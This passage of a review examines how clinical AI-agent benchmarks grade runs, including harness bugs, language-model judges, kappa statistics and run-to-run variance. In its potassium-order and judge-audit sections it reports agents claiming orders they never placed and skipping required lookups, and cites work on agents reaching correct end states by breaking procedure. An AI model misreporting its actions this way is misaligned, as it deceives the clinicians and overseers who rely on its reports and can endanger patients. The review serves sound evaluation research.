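Real records contain irregularities that the writer of an invented case might not think of. One question in FHIR-AgentBench is when a patient's respiratory rate first fell below 23 that day. The agent searched with the code for respiratory rate from LOINC, a standard list of codes for tests and measurements, found nothing, and reported that no such measurement existed. The hospital had stored the value, 21 breaths per minute, under a local code. In another case the agent searched the procedures for a patient's stoma output and answered 0, although the record held 68 entries among the observations.

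About 24% of the questions in FHIR-AgentBench have an empty answer because the patient has no matching record. Lee, Bach and colleagues kept these questions to test whether an agent will report that there is nothing to find. An agent trained on questions with definite answers might not do this.

One drawback of public records is that a model may have been trained on them. Lee, Chay and colleagues found that leading models had often memorized the table and column names of the two databases behind EHR-ChatQA and could write queries without exploring the database. They therefore renamed the tables and columns, changing "patients" to "demographics", for example. A good score on the renamed version is better evidence that an agent could navigate an unfamiliar hospital's database.

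PhysicianBench started with real patient records, but Liu and colleagues altered them heavily to protect privacy. They shifted laboratory values, removed some diagnoses and drugs at random, added plausible but irrelevant ones, and had language models rewrite the clinical notes. Physicians then checked that each task still made sense. The altered records are probably still closer to hospital data than invented records would be, but they no longer faithfully represent what a hospital stores.

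For χ-Bench, Chen, Metelski and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the case documents. Human annotators then worked through each candidate case in the simulator, and their recorded steps became the answer key. Automatic checks reduced the initial 523 tasks to 172, and the final set has 75. The team deliberately chose long tasks, so a score of 28% does not estimate how often an agent would fail on an average day's paperwork.

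How to interpret a failure depends on where the benchmark's correct answer comes from. FHIR-AgentBench calculates its answers with database queries, so a count that doesn't match is wrong, provided that the query was right. PhysicianBench takes its answers from the specialist who handled the original consultation. Its 11 reviewing physicians checked whether each task reflected that specialist's advice and remained clinically sound, but they did not solve the cases independently. *Don't stop the heart* found that clinicians can disagree even about potassium doses. Some of the "errors" in PhysicianBench may therefore be defensible disagreements with one specialist, although physician review should have removed the worst cases.

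### What the choice of tools changes

The number of tools is a poor measure of a benchmark's difficulty. EHR-ChatQA has a single SQL tool, but an agent can use it to run almost any query on the database, while PhysicianBench divides searches among nine narrower tools. χ-Bench has 87 tools across 20 simulated applications, along with a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, insurance rules and medical criteria. The handbook plays the same role as the written policy in τ-bench but is much larger, and the agent has to find the part that applies to its task.

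FHIR-AgentBench offers the clearest evidence that the tools themselves affect the score. Lee, Bach and colleagues gave the same model, o4-mini, different combinations of three components: a generator for precise FHIR queries, a simple retriever that fetches all records of one type, and an interpreter that runs Python code. They also listed the records needed to answer each question, so they could score the search separately from the answer. If *R* is the set of records the question requires and *R̂* the set the agent retrieved, then

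precision = |*R̂* ∩ *R*| / |*R̂*| and recall = |*R̂* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|.

Recall is the share of needed records that the agent retrieved. When o4-mini could search repeatedly but had only the retriever, its recall was 71% and it answered 20% of the questions correctly. With the code interpreter added, its recall was 68% and it answered 50% correctly.

Since recall barely changed, the improvement must have come mainly from better handling of the retrieved records. This is plausible because a patient's full record runs to about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and each model could take in only 32,000 at a time. Code isn't bound by that limit, so it can count or filter thousands of entries. The choice of model made less difference. With the same tools, the four tested models scored between 44% and 50%.

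Without the list of required records, a tester would know only that the agent with the retriever got four out of five questions wrong, and might try to improve its search.

### Simulated patients and users

A fixed record can answer a question such as "When did the pain start?" only if someone has prepared a reply. AgentClinic uses a language model to play the patient, so the doctor agent can ask anything, but its score then also depends on the patient model. With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy was 52% when GPT-4 played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. These differences are not much larger than the margins of about 3 points reported for such scores. Still, Schmidgall and colleagues noticed that the GPT-3.5 patient often just repeated the doctor's question, while the GPT-4 patient volunteered new symptoms.

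Using a model to supply test results is harder to justify. Three clinicians rated 20 dialogues, and one complained that a full blood count came back with only two of its values. If the doctor then misses the diagnosis, the error counts against the doctor's score. A stored table of results would have avoided this, and Schmidgall and colleagues themselves suggest a database tool.

AgentClinic also shows that a limit on run length can strongly affect the score. GPT-4's accuracy was 25% with 10 exchanges, 52% with 20 and 43% with 30. Part of the drop at 10 came from runs that ended without a diagnosis. The limits in the other benchmarks range from eight rounds in MedAgentBench to 100 in PhysicianBench, so failures to finish are not directly comparable across benchmarks.

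EHR-ChatQA uses deterministic database tools and limits randomness to the simulated user and the optional web search, where it is hard to avoid. In one task, the user asks about Lopressor, a brand name that doesn't appear in the database, and the agent has to discover that the hospital lists the drug as metoprolol tartrate. The simulated user has no access to the database or the correct answer, so it cannot accidentally reveal the solution.

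Simulated users also make mistakes, such as leaving out a condition they were supposed to mention or ending the conversation too early. Lee, Chay and colleagues use another model to review each finished conversation, and they repeat the run if the simulated user broke its instructions, whether or not the agent succeeded. Omitted conditions made up 41.8% of the errors that led to a repeat. Without this review, a tester would count many of the simulated user's errors as the agent's failures. The reviewing model can also be wrong.

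Including a user in the benchmark takes more work, but it lets researchers test how agents handle clarifying questions. MedAgentBench cannot test this because each task gives the agent all the information it needs at the start. In EHR-ChatQA, o4-mini succeeded in 81.3% of trials when the user added conditions step by step, but in 35.8% when the user changed the goal in response to what the agent found.

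### Programs and models as graders

PhysicianBench divides its tasks into a total of 670 checkpoints and uses three kinds of grader. Programs check the server for orders. Language models grade reasoning and written notes against a rubric. Hybrid graders handle exact answers that appear in prose. A model extracts a number, such as a stroke-risk score, from the agent's notes, and a program compares it with the value calculated from the record.

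One of its tasks concerns a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, a hormone deficiency that starts outside the adrenal glands. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the relevant records but diagnosed the primary form, in which the glands themselves fail. Its written plan recommended fludrocortisone, a drug she did not need that can raise blood pressure and lower potassium. The plan also called for an urgent cardiology referral, which the agent never ordered.

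Liu and colleagues published the six checkpoints for this task, and the agent passed two. A program checks for the referral and can establish with near certainty that no referral exists. The wrong diagnosis appeared only in the text of the plan, so a program that inspects orders would have missed it. Four of the six checkpoints, including the one that should catch fludrocortisone, rely on a model's judgement. This lets the benchmark cover much more of a doctor's work than MedAgentBench does, but testers have to trust the model's judgement.

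Lee, Bach and colleagues checked how far such trust is justified for short factual answers. They reviewed 500 of their grading model's decisions by hand and disagreed with 17. The grader had rejected nine correct answers and accepted eight wrong ones, so the errors nearly cancelled out. Treatment plans are harder to judge than dates or counts, so this result shouldn't be carried over to them. χ-Bench limits the influence of its judge by also requiring each run to pass a set of fixed checks. A lenient judge therefore cannot pass a run that left the case in the wrong status, though a harsh one can still fail a good run.

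A PhysicianBench task counts as solved only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent that passed each one independently 89% of the time would solve about 46% of tasks, roughly GPT-5.5's score. Real checkpoints are not independent, since a wrong diagnosis also leads to wrong documentation, but the calculation shows that an agent can score low on tasks despite a high success rate on individual steps. The task score is the relevant one for a tester who wants to know whether an agent can work unsupervised, while the checkpoint results are more useful to a developer who wants to know what to repair.

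The published breakdown of failures doesn't show whether agents are worse at clinical reasoning than at other skills, because it gives only each checkpoint type's share of the total. On average, half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, and Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. But three of the six checkpoints in the adrenal task test reasoning. If that mix is typical, reasoning would account for half of the failures even if agents were equally likely to fail every type of checkpoint. The failure rate within each type would show whether they are worse at reasoning.

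### Comparing the best scores

Each benchmark in the table defines success differently, so the scores can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty. The ranking of models also varies between benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on PhysicianBench (46.3% to 31.7%) but lower on χ-Bench (20.9% to 28.0%).

One reason may be the software around the models. Liu and colleagues ran every model in the same loop of about 300 lines of code, so that differences in results would come from the models. Chen, Metelski and colleagues ran these two models in their developers' own agent programs, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. This is closer to what a hospital might buy, but it tests the model and the program as a unit. The tasks also differ, and χ-Bench has only 75 of them, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 37% for Opus 4.6 and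 from about 13% to 29% for GPT-5.5.

The scores also go out of date quickly. The AgentClinic paper appeared in April 2026, but its best result comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model family that led MedAgentBench's first tests. PhysicianBench's public leaderboard still listed the paper's original 12 models in June 2026. A developer who wants to use a newer model would have to rerun the benchmark, preferably with both the original scaffold and the new one, to tell whether any improvement comes from the model or from the software around it.

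## How much of a score comes from the test itself?

The same run can pass one grader and fail another. A fault in the harness can also lower a score even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Either effect can be larger than the difference between two leading models, so a tester needs to know what the grader reads and whether the harness works before crediting a score to the model.

### Five ways to grade a potassium order

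In one of the two wrong potassium runs described earlier, the agent ordered 20 mEq instead of 30, and in the other it claimed an order it never placed. A third failure is harder to spot. If the patient's level is 4.1, the patient needs no potassium, so an agent that never looks up the level and places no order leaves the same record as a careful agent.

| Grader | Agent orders 20 mEq | Agent claims an order but places none | Level is 4.1; agent never looks and orders nothing |
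| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payload check | Fails the run | Fails the run | Passes it |
| Comparison of the final record | Fails the run | Fails the run | Passes it |
| Query of the tool-call log | Fails the run if a rule covers the dose | Fails the run | Fails the run if a rule requires the lookup |
| Text match on the final message | Fails the run if the message gives the dose | Passes it | Passes it |
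| Language model as judge | Depends on what it can read | Depends on what it can read | Depends on what it can read |

MedAgentBench's payload checks do not test whether a record server would accept an order. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models five times on each of 50 MedAgentBench tasks and also tested requests on the record server itself. The agents sent some orders to an address that the server rejects. The harness had returned a success message for these orders, so the agents had no reason to correct the address. A pass or fail verdict can also hide what the agent did. With the larger model at its more random setting, 43 tasks led to at least one order. In 22 of those tasks, all five runs failed even though their orders differed.

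Comparing final records, as τ-bench does, can also measure how far a run went wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, give formulas for this in a benchmark of simulated messaging, shopping and stock-trading software. Let *T* be the number of stored items that must change, *M* the number the agent changed correctly, and *M*_b the number it changed that should have stayed the same. Then

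completion rate *R*_c = *M* / *T* and misbehaving rate *R*_b = *M*_b / *T*.

A run is correct only if *R*_c = 1 and *R*_b = 0. The comparison ignores timestamps and random identifiers, which leaves six fields in the correct potassium order, so *T* = 6. An agent that orders 20 mEq gets only the dose wrong, so *R*_c is 5/6, or about 0.83. An agent that places the correct order and adds an unneeded six-field magnesium order has *R*_c = 1 but also *R*_b = 1. For the patient with a potassium level of 4.1, *T* is zero and neither rate is defined, so a clinical grader would need a separate rule for tasks where the right action is to do nothing.

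A query of the tool-call log can find lookups, which don't appear in the final record. But the query checks only what someone thought to write a rule for.

Text matching takes little compute and is repeatable, but its rule can still be wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a grader that looks for "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France, and so always accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". A grader that looks for "30 mEq" would likewise accept "I was unable to order the 30 mEq".

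### What a language-model judge needs to read

Language-model judges also make mistakes. To measure these, Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, made 416 copies of 193 correct MedAgentBench runs and planted one error in each copy. Some copies had a potassium or magnesium dose ten times too high or too low, and others lacked the laboratory lookup that should come before an order. Six openly available models then judged the originals and the copies separately.

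The main measure is paired discrimination, Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*, where *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number in which the judge flagged only the faulty copy, and *b*₀₁ is the number in which it flagged only the correct original. A judge that flags every run catches every error but has a Δ of zero. The results below are averages over the six judges, all instructed to examine each step.

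| What the judge could read | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when it changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus tool replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The tool replies matter so much because judges have nothing else to compare the agent's claims with. Adding the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at detecting misreported values. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine of them included the fact that the reported value contradicted the record.

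Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a medically trained version of the general model Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

When errors are rare, most warnings from even a good judge are false alarms. If 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

MedAgentBench's own grader caught 91% of the planted errors, but it passed all 38 runs with a missing lookup. A rule-based checker that read the log caught all 38 but missed all 60 orders with a wrong code, because its rules did not cover codes. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of all the errors, or 97% when combined with the checker.

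These rates come from fairly blatant errors. A tenfold overdose is easier to notice than a dose of 20 mEq in place of 30. Also, a script rather than an agent produced 32 of the 34 correct runs with a drug order.

Agents also skipped lookups in ordinary runs, where no one had planted the error. The checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 ordinary runs that MedAgentBench's grader accepted. In all nine, the agent was right to order nothing but had never retrieved the result that would justify this.

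The problem looks much larger elsewhere. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which tool-using agents reached the right final state by breaking the required procedure in 27% to 78% of their reported successes. The problem is probably smaller on MedAgentBench partly because most of its tasks take only one or two steps, which leaves little procedure to break.

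### HealthCraft and its safety rule

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes an emergency medicine benchmark that combines log queries, text matching and a language-model judge. It is a useful case because it documents faults in its own harness and tests its judge.

The agent has 24 tools. Twelve search or read the record and reference material. Four do calculations and checks, such as estimating how long a transfer to another hospital would take. Six change the record, for example by creating an order, and two carry out a whole discharge or transfer.

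A program generates the record from a fixed random seed, so every run starts with the same 3,987 entries, including patients, beds, staff and treatment plans. The tools are deterministic. Searches return at most ten results and don't indicate whether more exist. This is a deliberate version of the silent failures described earlier.

Each model runs each of the 195 tasks three times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. Graders check 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, about 12 per task, and 515 of these are safety-critical. In one type of task, a patient's chest pain could come from a heart attack or from a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Anti-clotting drugs help in the first case and can kill in the second, so a typical safety-critical criterion is that the agent did not order them. A program can check this in the log, but the language-model judge decides 63.5% of the criteria.

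The reward for a run τ is

- *r*(τ) = 0 if the run fails any safety-critical criterion
- *r*(τ) = (criteria met) / (all criteria) otherwise.

An agent that meets ten of a task's 11 criteria earns a reward of 10/11, or about 0.91, if it left a detail out of the notes, but 0 if it broke the ban on anticlotting drugs. The run fails either way because a pass requires meeting every criterion, so the safety rule lowers the average reward but does not affect the pass rate.

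| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs passed (95% interval) | 24.8% (21.5–28.4%) | 12.6% (10.2–15.6%) |
| Tasks passed at least once in three runs | 37.9% | 24.6% |
| Tasks passed in all three runs | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |
| Runs with a safety-critical failure (95% interval) | 27.5% (24.1–31.3%) | 34.0% (30.3–37.9%) |

The intervals treat all 585 runs of a model as independent, although three runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the 195 tasks are treated as the independent units instead, the pass-rate intervals widen to roughly 20–30% and 9–16% but still do not overlap.

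The published averages also show that many failed runs came close to passing. About 48% of Claude's runs broke no safety rule but did not pass, and they met 81% of their criteria on average, missing about two. This kind of pass rate is very sensitive to mistakes in the test, because no agent can pass a task that has even one impossible criterion.

This matters most for the tasks with many steps, where Claude passed 1.0% of runs and GPT-5.4 passed none. Dent attributes the drop to the safety rule, since one violation reduces the reward to zero. The rule can explain low rewards, but not low pass rates. The agents often met only 40–60% of the criteria on these tasks, so those runs would have failed even without the rule.

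The figures also conflict. One pass in Claude's 99 runs would leave at least 32 of the 33 tasks without a pass from either model, but the paper reports 21. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers who see a 0% pass rate over many trials to suspect a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. A human expert using the same tools could show whether these tasks can be passed.

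### Six bugs in the harness

Dent had already found six bugs in the test, which was good reason to suspect it. Earlier scores, from a version called v7, had circulated before anyone noticed the bugs.

| Bug | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| The grader dropped some qualifying details when it read the arguments of a tool call | Wrong verdicts on criteria that depended on those details |
| The tool descriptions given to the agent did not match the server's own rules | The server rejected calls that followed the description |
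| Some patient records lacked links to service requests | The agent could not find or use items that the criteria required |
| The harness inserted policy text twice into some prompts | Relevant clinical information no longer fitted into the prompt |
| The loader silently fell back on five medical conditions if the full set of 370 was unavailable | The agent worked with a fraction of the intended medical knowledge |
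| The transfer tool marked a transfer complete before the receiving hospital's confirmation reached the log | Checks on the order of events could go wrong |

After the fixes in v8, Claude's average reward fell from 0.730 to 0.634, while GPT-5.4's rose from 0.264 to 0.546, shrinking the gap from 0.466 to 0.088. Claude's pass rate moved from 26.8% to 24.8%, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's rose from 4.6% to 12.6%, which is hard to explain by chance. Claude leads on both measures in both versions, with a smaller lead in v8, although the paper describes the change as a "re-ordering" of the two models. Anyone choosing a model on the v7 figures would have thought GPT-5.4 far worse than the corrected test suggests.

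Dent blames GPT-5.4's low early scores mainly on faults in the tools. Suppose the tool description tells the agent to name the receiving hospital in a field called `hospital`, but the server accepts only `facility`. A model that follows the description literally sends `hospital`, gets an error, and may send the same field again. A model that responds to the error message tries another name and succeeds. According to Dent, GPT-5.4 followed the descriptions literally, while Claude responded to the errors.

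Claude also took a median of about 49 turns per run, against 8 for GPT-5.4, so it had more chances to recover. Recovering from a badly described tool is a useful skill, since hospital software has such faults too. But a tester who believes the tools are correct will read the result as a difference in medical competence.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The six fixes went in together, and nobody reran the benchmark with each one switched on or off. Two bugs can also interact. If the server rejects an agent's transfer request because of a wrong field name, the agent never reaches the bug in the order of events, so fixing that second bug alone would change nothing. Testing every combination of the six fixes would take 64 versions of the harness, but even a smaller test that restored one bug at a time would have shown which mattered most.

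Dent partly separated the effect of the new grader from that of the other changes by grading the old v7 runs again with the v8 grader. This changed 611 verdicts on individual criteria, 602 of them from met to not met. That suggests the old grader was too lenient, which fits the fall in Claude's score. It fits less well with the first bug, which the paper says made some safety criteria impossible to meet. If the stricter grader also lowered GPT-5.4's scores, the repairs to the tools and prompts must have raised them by more than the published increase. The average reward of the regraded v7 runs would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the number of changed verdicts.

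Dent is the paper's only author and works at GOATnote, a small company. No independent replication of HealthCraft seems to exist yet. Ghafouri cites it but ran MedAgentBench instead. The code, tasks and criteria are public, so another group could rerun the evaluation.

### How often the judge credited missing calls

In HealthCraft, GPT-5.4 judges Claude's runs and Claude judges GPT-5.4's, so neither model judges its own. This removes one source of bias but introduces another, because the two models' scores come from different judges. If GPT-5.4 is the more lenient judge, Claude's lead is partly an effect of the grading. Having both judges grade a sample of both models' runs would measure any difference in leniency.

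To test the judging, Dent rewrote 44 judge-decided criteria as queries of the tool-call log. Three runs by each of the two models gave 264 comparisons, each pairing the judge's verdict with the query's. The following counts are calculated from the published rates.

| | Log query: met | Log query: not met | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: met | 162 | 48 | 210 |
| Judge: not met | 15 | 39 | 54 |
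| Total | 177 | 87 | 264 |

The judge and the log agreed in 201 cases, or 76.1%. In 46 of the 63 disagreements, the judge marked the criterion as met although the log showed no successful call of the required kind. The grader's mistake resembles the agent's in the potassium run, where the agent sent a confident message but placed no order. Six of the disagreements involved safety-critical criteria, and in five of those the judge marked the criterion as met without the required call.

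The figure of 46 may be somewhat too high, because the program that sorted the disagreements by cause checked for missing calls before it checked for drugs under a different name. An agent that ordered the right drug under an unexpected name could therefore be counted as having ordered nothing. Dent wants physicians to review 26 of the 44 criteria before the log queries replace the judge on them, so the published scores still include the judge's verdicts.

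Writing log queries also takes judgement. A fault in the simulator, separate from the six bugs, made it reject correct orders for blood products. The judge gave agents credit for trying, so Dent wrote a rule that counted failed calls as attempts. The first version also credited a run in which the agent omitted a required field from its orders and never produced a valid one. The final version counts a failed call only if the error came from the simulator.

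### Why kappa falls when almost everything passes

An agreement of 76.1% sounds better than it is. The judge passed 80% of the cases, and two graders who both pass most runs will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e),

where *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected if each grader kept its overall pass rate but assigned its verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the audit,

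*p*_e = (210/264 × 177/264) + (54/264 × 87/264) ≈ 0.601,

so κ = (0.761 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), which comes to 0.402 before rounding.

Kappa depends heavily on how common passes are, even when graders agree equally often. Suppose two graders agree on 92 of 100 runs. If each passes 50 runs, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.84. If each passes 95, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and kappa drops to about 0.16.

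Dent found that when the judge graded 100 criteria repeatedly, it agreed with itself 92.0% of the time on runs of more than 40 turns and 72.9% of the time on runs of 15 to 40 turns. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower on the longer runs, at 0.306 compared with 0.542.

The paper treats the low kappa values as a statistical artefact and argues that the usual target of 0.80 is wrong for this audit. That is partly right, since a correct log query cannot agree well with a judge that often invents tool calls. But a low kappa also reflects real disagreement about which runs fail. In the example with 95 passes, each grader fails five runs, but only one run is on both lists. Someone using the test to find dangerous runs would therefore get a mostly different list from each grader.

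For that purpose, the rate at which the judge passed unmet criteria is simpler and more useful than kappa. In the audit, the judge passed 48 of the 87 cases (55%) in which the log query showed that the criterion was unmet. The 44 audited criteria were easy for a program to check, so this rate may not hold for the other criteria.

The pass rate also depends on the tasks. Most HealthCraft tasks call for action, so Dent added ten in which the agent should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50% of these runs and GPT-5.4 passed 53%, a difference of one run in 30. The agents met "did not order" criteria 96% of the time, often because they were unlikely to order the test or drug anyway. The new tasks still exposed two dangerous errors, including starting insulin in four of six runs for a patient with normal blood sugar, whose illness came from alcohol and starvation.

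### Harness faults on other leaderboards

HealthCraft is one benchmark with one author. Stronger evidence that harness faults can distort comparisons comes from outside medicine. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) assessed ten agent benchmarks. It found that seven had flawed tasks or environments and seven had flawed methods of judging success.

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced specific faults to their causes. One fault affected the airline tasks of τ-bench on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. Nine models had run there with two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one for general use. On tasks that involved the database, scores were 13 points lower with the general scaffold.

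The benchmark grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. The general scaffold often stopped after sending a closing message, which did not count as a formal ending, so the harness graded only 51% of its runs and stored the others as failures. Liu graded the ungraded runs under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agents. The general scaffold's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the gap disappeared.

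Much of that rise came from tasks whose correct final database is the same as the initial one, so an agent that changed nothing passed. On tasks that required a change, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In each newly passed run on those tasks, the log recorded the agent making the required change.

The same leaderboard had a fault that could mislead anyone querying its logs. The grader ran the reference solution in the agent's environment to work out the correct final database, and the harness stored those calls as the agent's own. Liu found such calls in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the log contained the complete correct sequence. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced both faults on their own data and added warnings, but left the archived records unchanged.

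Regrading old runs can introduce new errors. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the regrading program misread the type of four files and rebuilt their environment without the simulated user's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program printed warnings about individual calls but still produced a score for each file.

Liu recommends that leaderboards label every logged call with who made it, state which grader version produced each score, and publish the share of runs that the grader processed. Printing "graded 51%" beside the general scaffold's 0.30 would have given readers a reason to doubt the 13-point gap.

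## Why do runs differ when the tools do not?

Deterministic tools always give the same reply to the same call, but the agent still chooses which calls to make. In the potassium task, an agent can order 30 mEq in one run and 20 mEq in the next, even though the patient, the instruction and the tools are the same. The noise floor of a test is how much its runs differ when the tester changes nothing. A tester who hasn't measured it can't tell whether a different result comes from a new prompt or from chance.

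### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every possible token *i* a score *z*_i, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*_i = exp(*z*_i / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j / *T*).

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. *T* is the temperature, and lowering it makes the highest-scoring token more likely. Suppose the model is about to write a dose, and "30" scores one point higher than the only alternative, "20". The agent will write "20" 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, 19% of the time at 0.7, and almost never at 0.05. If the scores are only 0.1 apart, it will still write "20" about 12% of the time at 0.05. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

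A different token early in a run can change everything after it, because the model's output becomes part of its input. For example, if the agent searches with a different code, it gets a different reply and may take a different next step.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much runs differ, using ten deterministic tools for office work such as email and calendars. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ran each of 19 tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. Between pairs of runs, the sequence of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments of the calls varied more, with an average consistency of 0.69. This score is the number of argument values two calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two potassium orders with the same patient and drug but different doses would score 0.5, because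 they share two of four distinct values.

When runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Vague requests made arguments less consistent (0.52, compared with 0.72 for clear ones).

Yagubyan calls the variation in arguments benign because it did not predict whether a run succeeded. That conclusion shouldn't be applied to clinical orders, where the dose is an argument. It also depends partly on the grader, which failed any run that skipped a required tool but checked only a few key arguments against expected patterns.

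### Rounding errors on shared servers

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the scores can still change slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Each of a model's scores depends on a very large number of such sums.

Servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the hardware divides up the additions according to batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on which other requests are in its batch. This usually has no visible effect, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that a tiny difference can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied for the highest score.

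*The Token Not Taken* (2026) follows an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that users see variation because the batch changes from one request to the next. On this account, the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, so the common explanation of rounding alone is incomplete. This suggests writing the underlying programs so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software has begun to adopt such programs. But the number and type of graphics processors and the precision of the stored numbers can also change a model's output, so a tester has to keep those fixed too.

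Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of batching before they tested any agent. They sent clinical questions to two small models on their own computer, repeating each request 20 times. With greedy decoding and one request at a time, each of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting gave the same answer all 20 times. When other requests ran alongside, four of the 12 gave two or three different answers. Fixing the random seed, which makes the software draw the same random numbers each time, did not prevent these differences.

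The differences were small. One prompt asked for the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient, and the three versions of the answer gave the same action in different words. A prompt that asked only for a laboratory value always got the same answer. Batching may rarely change a simple order, but these were single short answers, and a small difference has many more chances to change the outcome of a long run. Jiang and colleagues set the temperature to zero for 11 of the 12 models they tested on MedAgentBench, but this does not guarantee that a rerun on a shared server would give the same result.

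### Changes behind the same model name

Many developers rent a model from a provider and select it by name, but the provider can change what that name refers to. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers update model weights, safety policies and server software without changing the address that customers use.

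Outsiders can sometimes detect these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that requests a single token from a service and records the probabilities it returns. The researchers checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 services and seven providers. They asked two of the providers about the changes, and both declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Even when a model's published weights stay the same, a hosting company may not serve it the same way every week.

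More runs do not solve this problem. Twenty runs in one afternoon show sampling variation well, but they probably all use the same version of the service. If a tester compares them with 20 runs from three months earlier, any difference could come from the provider's changes or the tester's own. Rerunning the old test at the same time as the new one is the safest way to compare them. Published scores have the same problem because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) argues, the model a provider serves today may not be the one that was evaluated.

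### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When runs vary, a single success rate leaves out how the successes are distributed. Two measures describe this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a task has *c* successes in *n* runs, Yao and colleagues give these estimates:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

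Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, which is zero if *k* is larger than *n*. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent places the correct potassium order in four of five runs. There are ten ways to choose three of the five. Only one run failed, so every choice of three contains at least one success, and four of the ten choices contain nothing else:

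pass@3 = 1 − C(1, 3) / C(5, 3) = 1 − 0/10 = 1

pass^3 = C(4, 3) / C(5, 3) = 4/10 = 0.4

The same five runs can therefore give a perfect score or a poor one. Some papers instead estimate pass^3 as (*c*/*n*)³, which here is 0.512. That estimate is too high on average because it treats the observed success rate as exact. Either estimate is very rough for a single task, since four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 38% and 96%. The measures therefore become useful only when averaged over many tasks.

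Pass@k suits tasks where several attempts can be checked and a good one kept, such as writing code that has automatic tests. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that places orders, because each patient receives whatever a single run ordered, and the next patient with the same problem depends on another run.

Jiang and colleagues rejected pass@k for MedAgentBench and scored a single attempt at each task, because one incorrect action can have serious consequences in healthcare and an agent in use would have only one attempt. This is a good argument against passing an agent that succeeds in only one of several tries. It's also an argument for running each task more than once, since a single attempt cannot show whether the result would repeat.

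An agent that always passes the same 70% of tasks and an agent that has a 70% chance of passing any task would both score about 70% with one run per task. But the share of tasks passed in all five of five runs (pass^5) would be 70% for the first agent and about 17% for the second. Real agents fall in between. GPT-5.5 passed 46.3% of its runs on PhysicianBench. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed all three runs on about 10% of tasks, but Liu and colleagues report 28%. HealthCraft found a similar pattern, with Claude Opus 4.6 passing 13.8% of tasks in all three runs.

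### Five runs on the same patient

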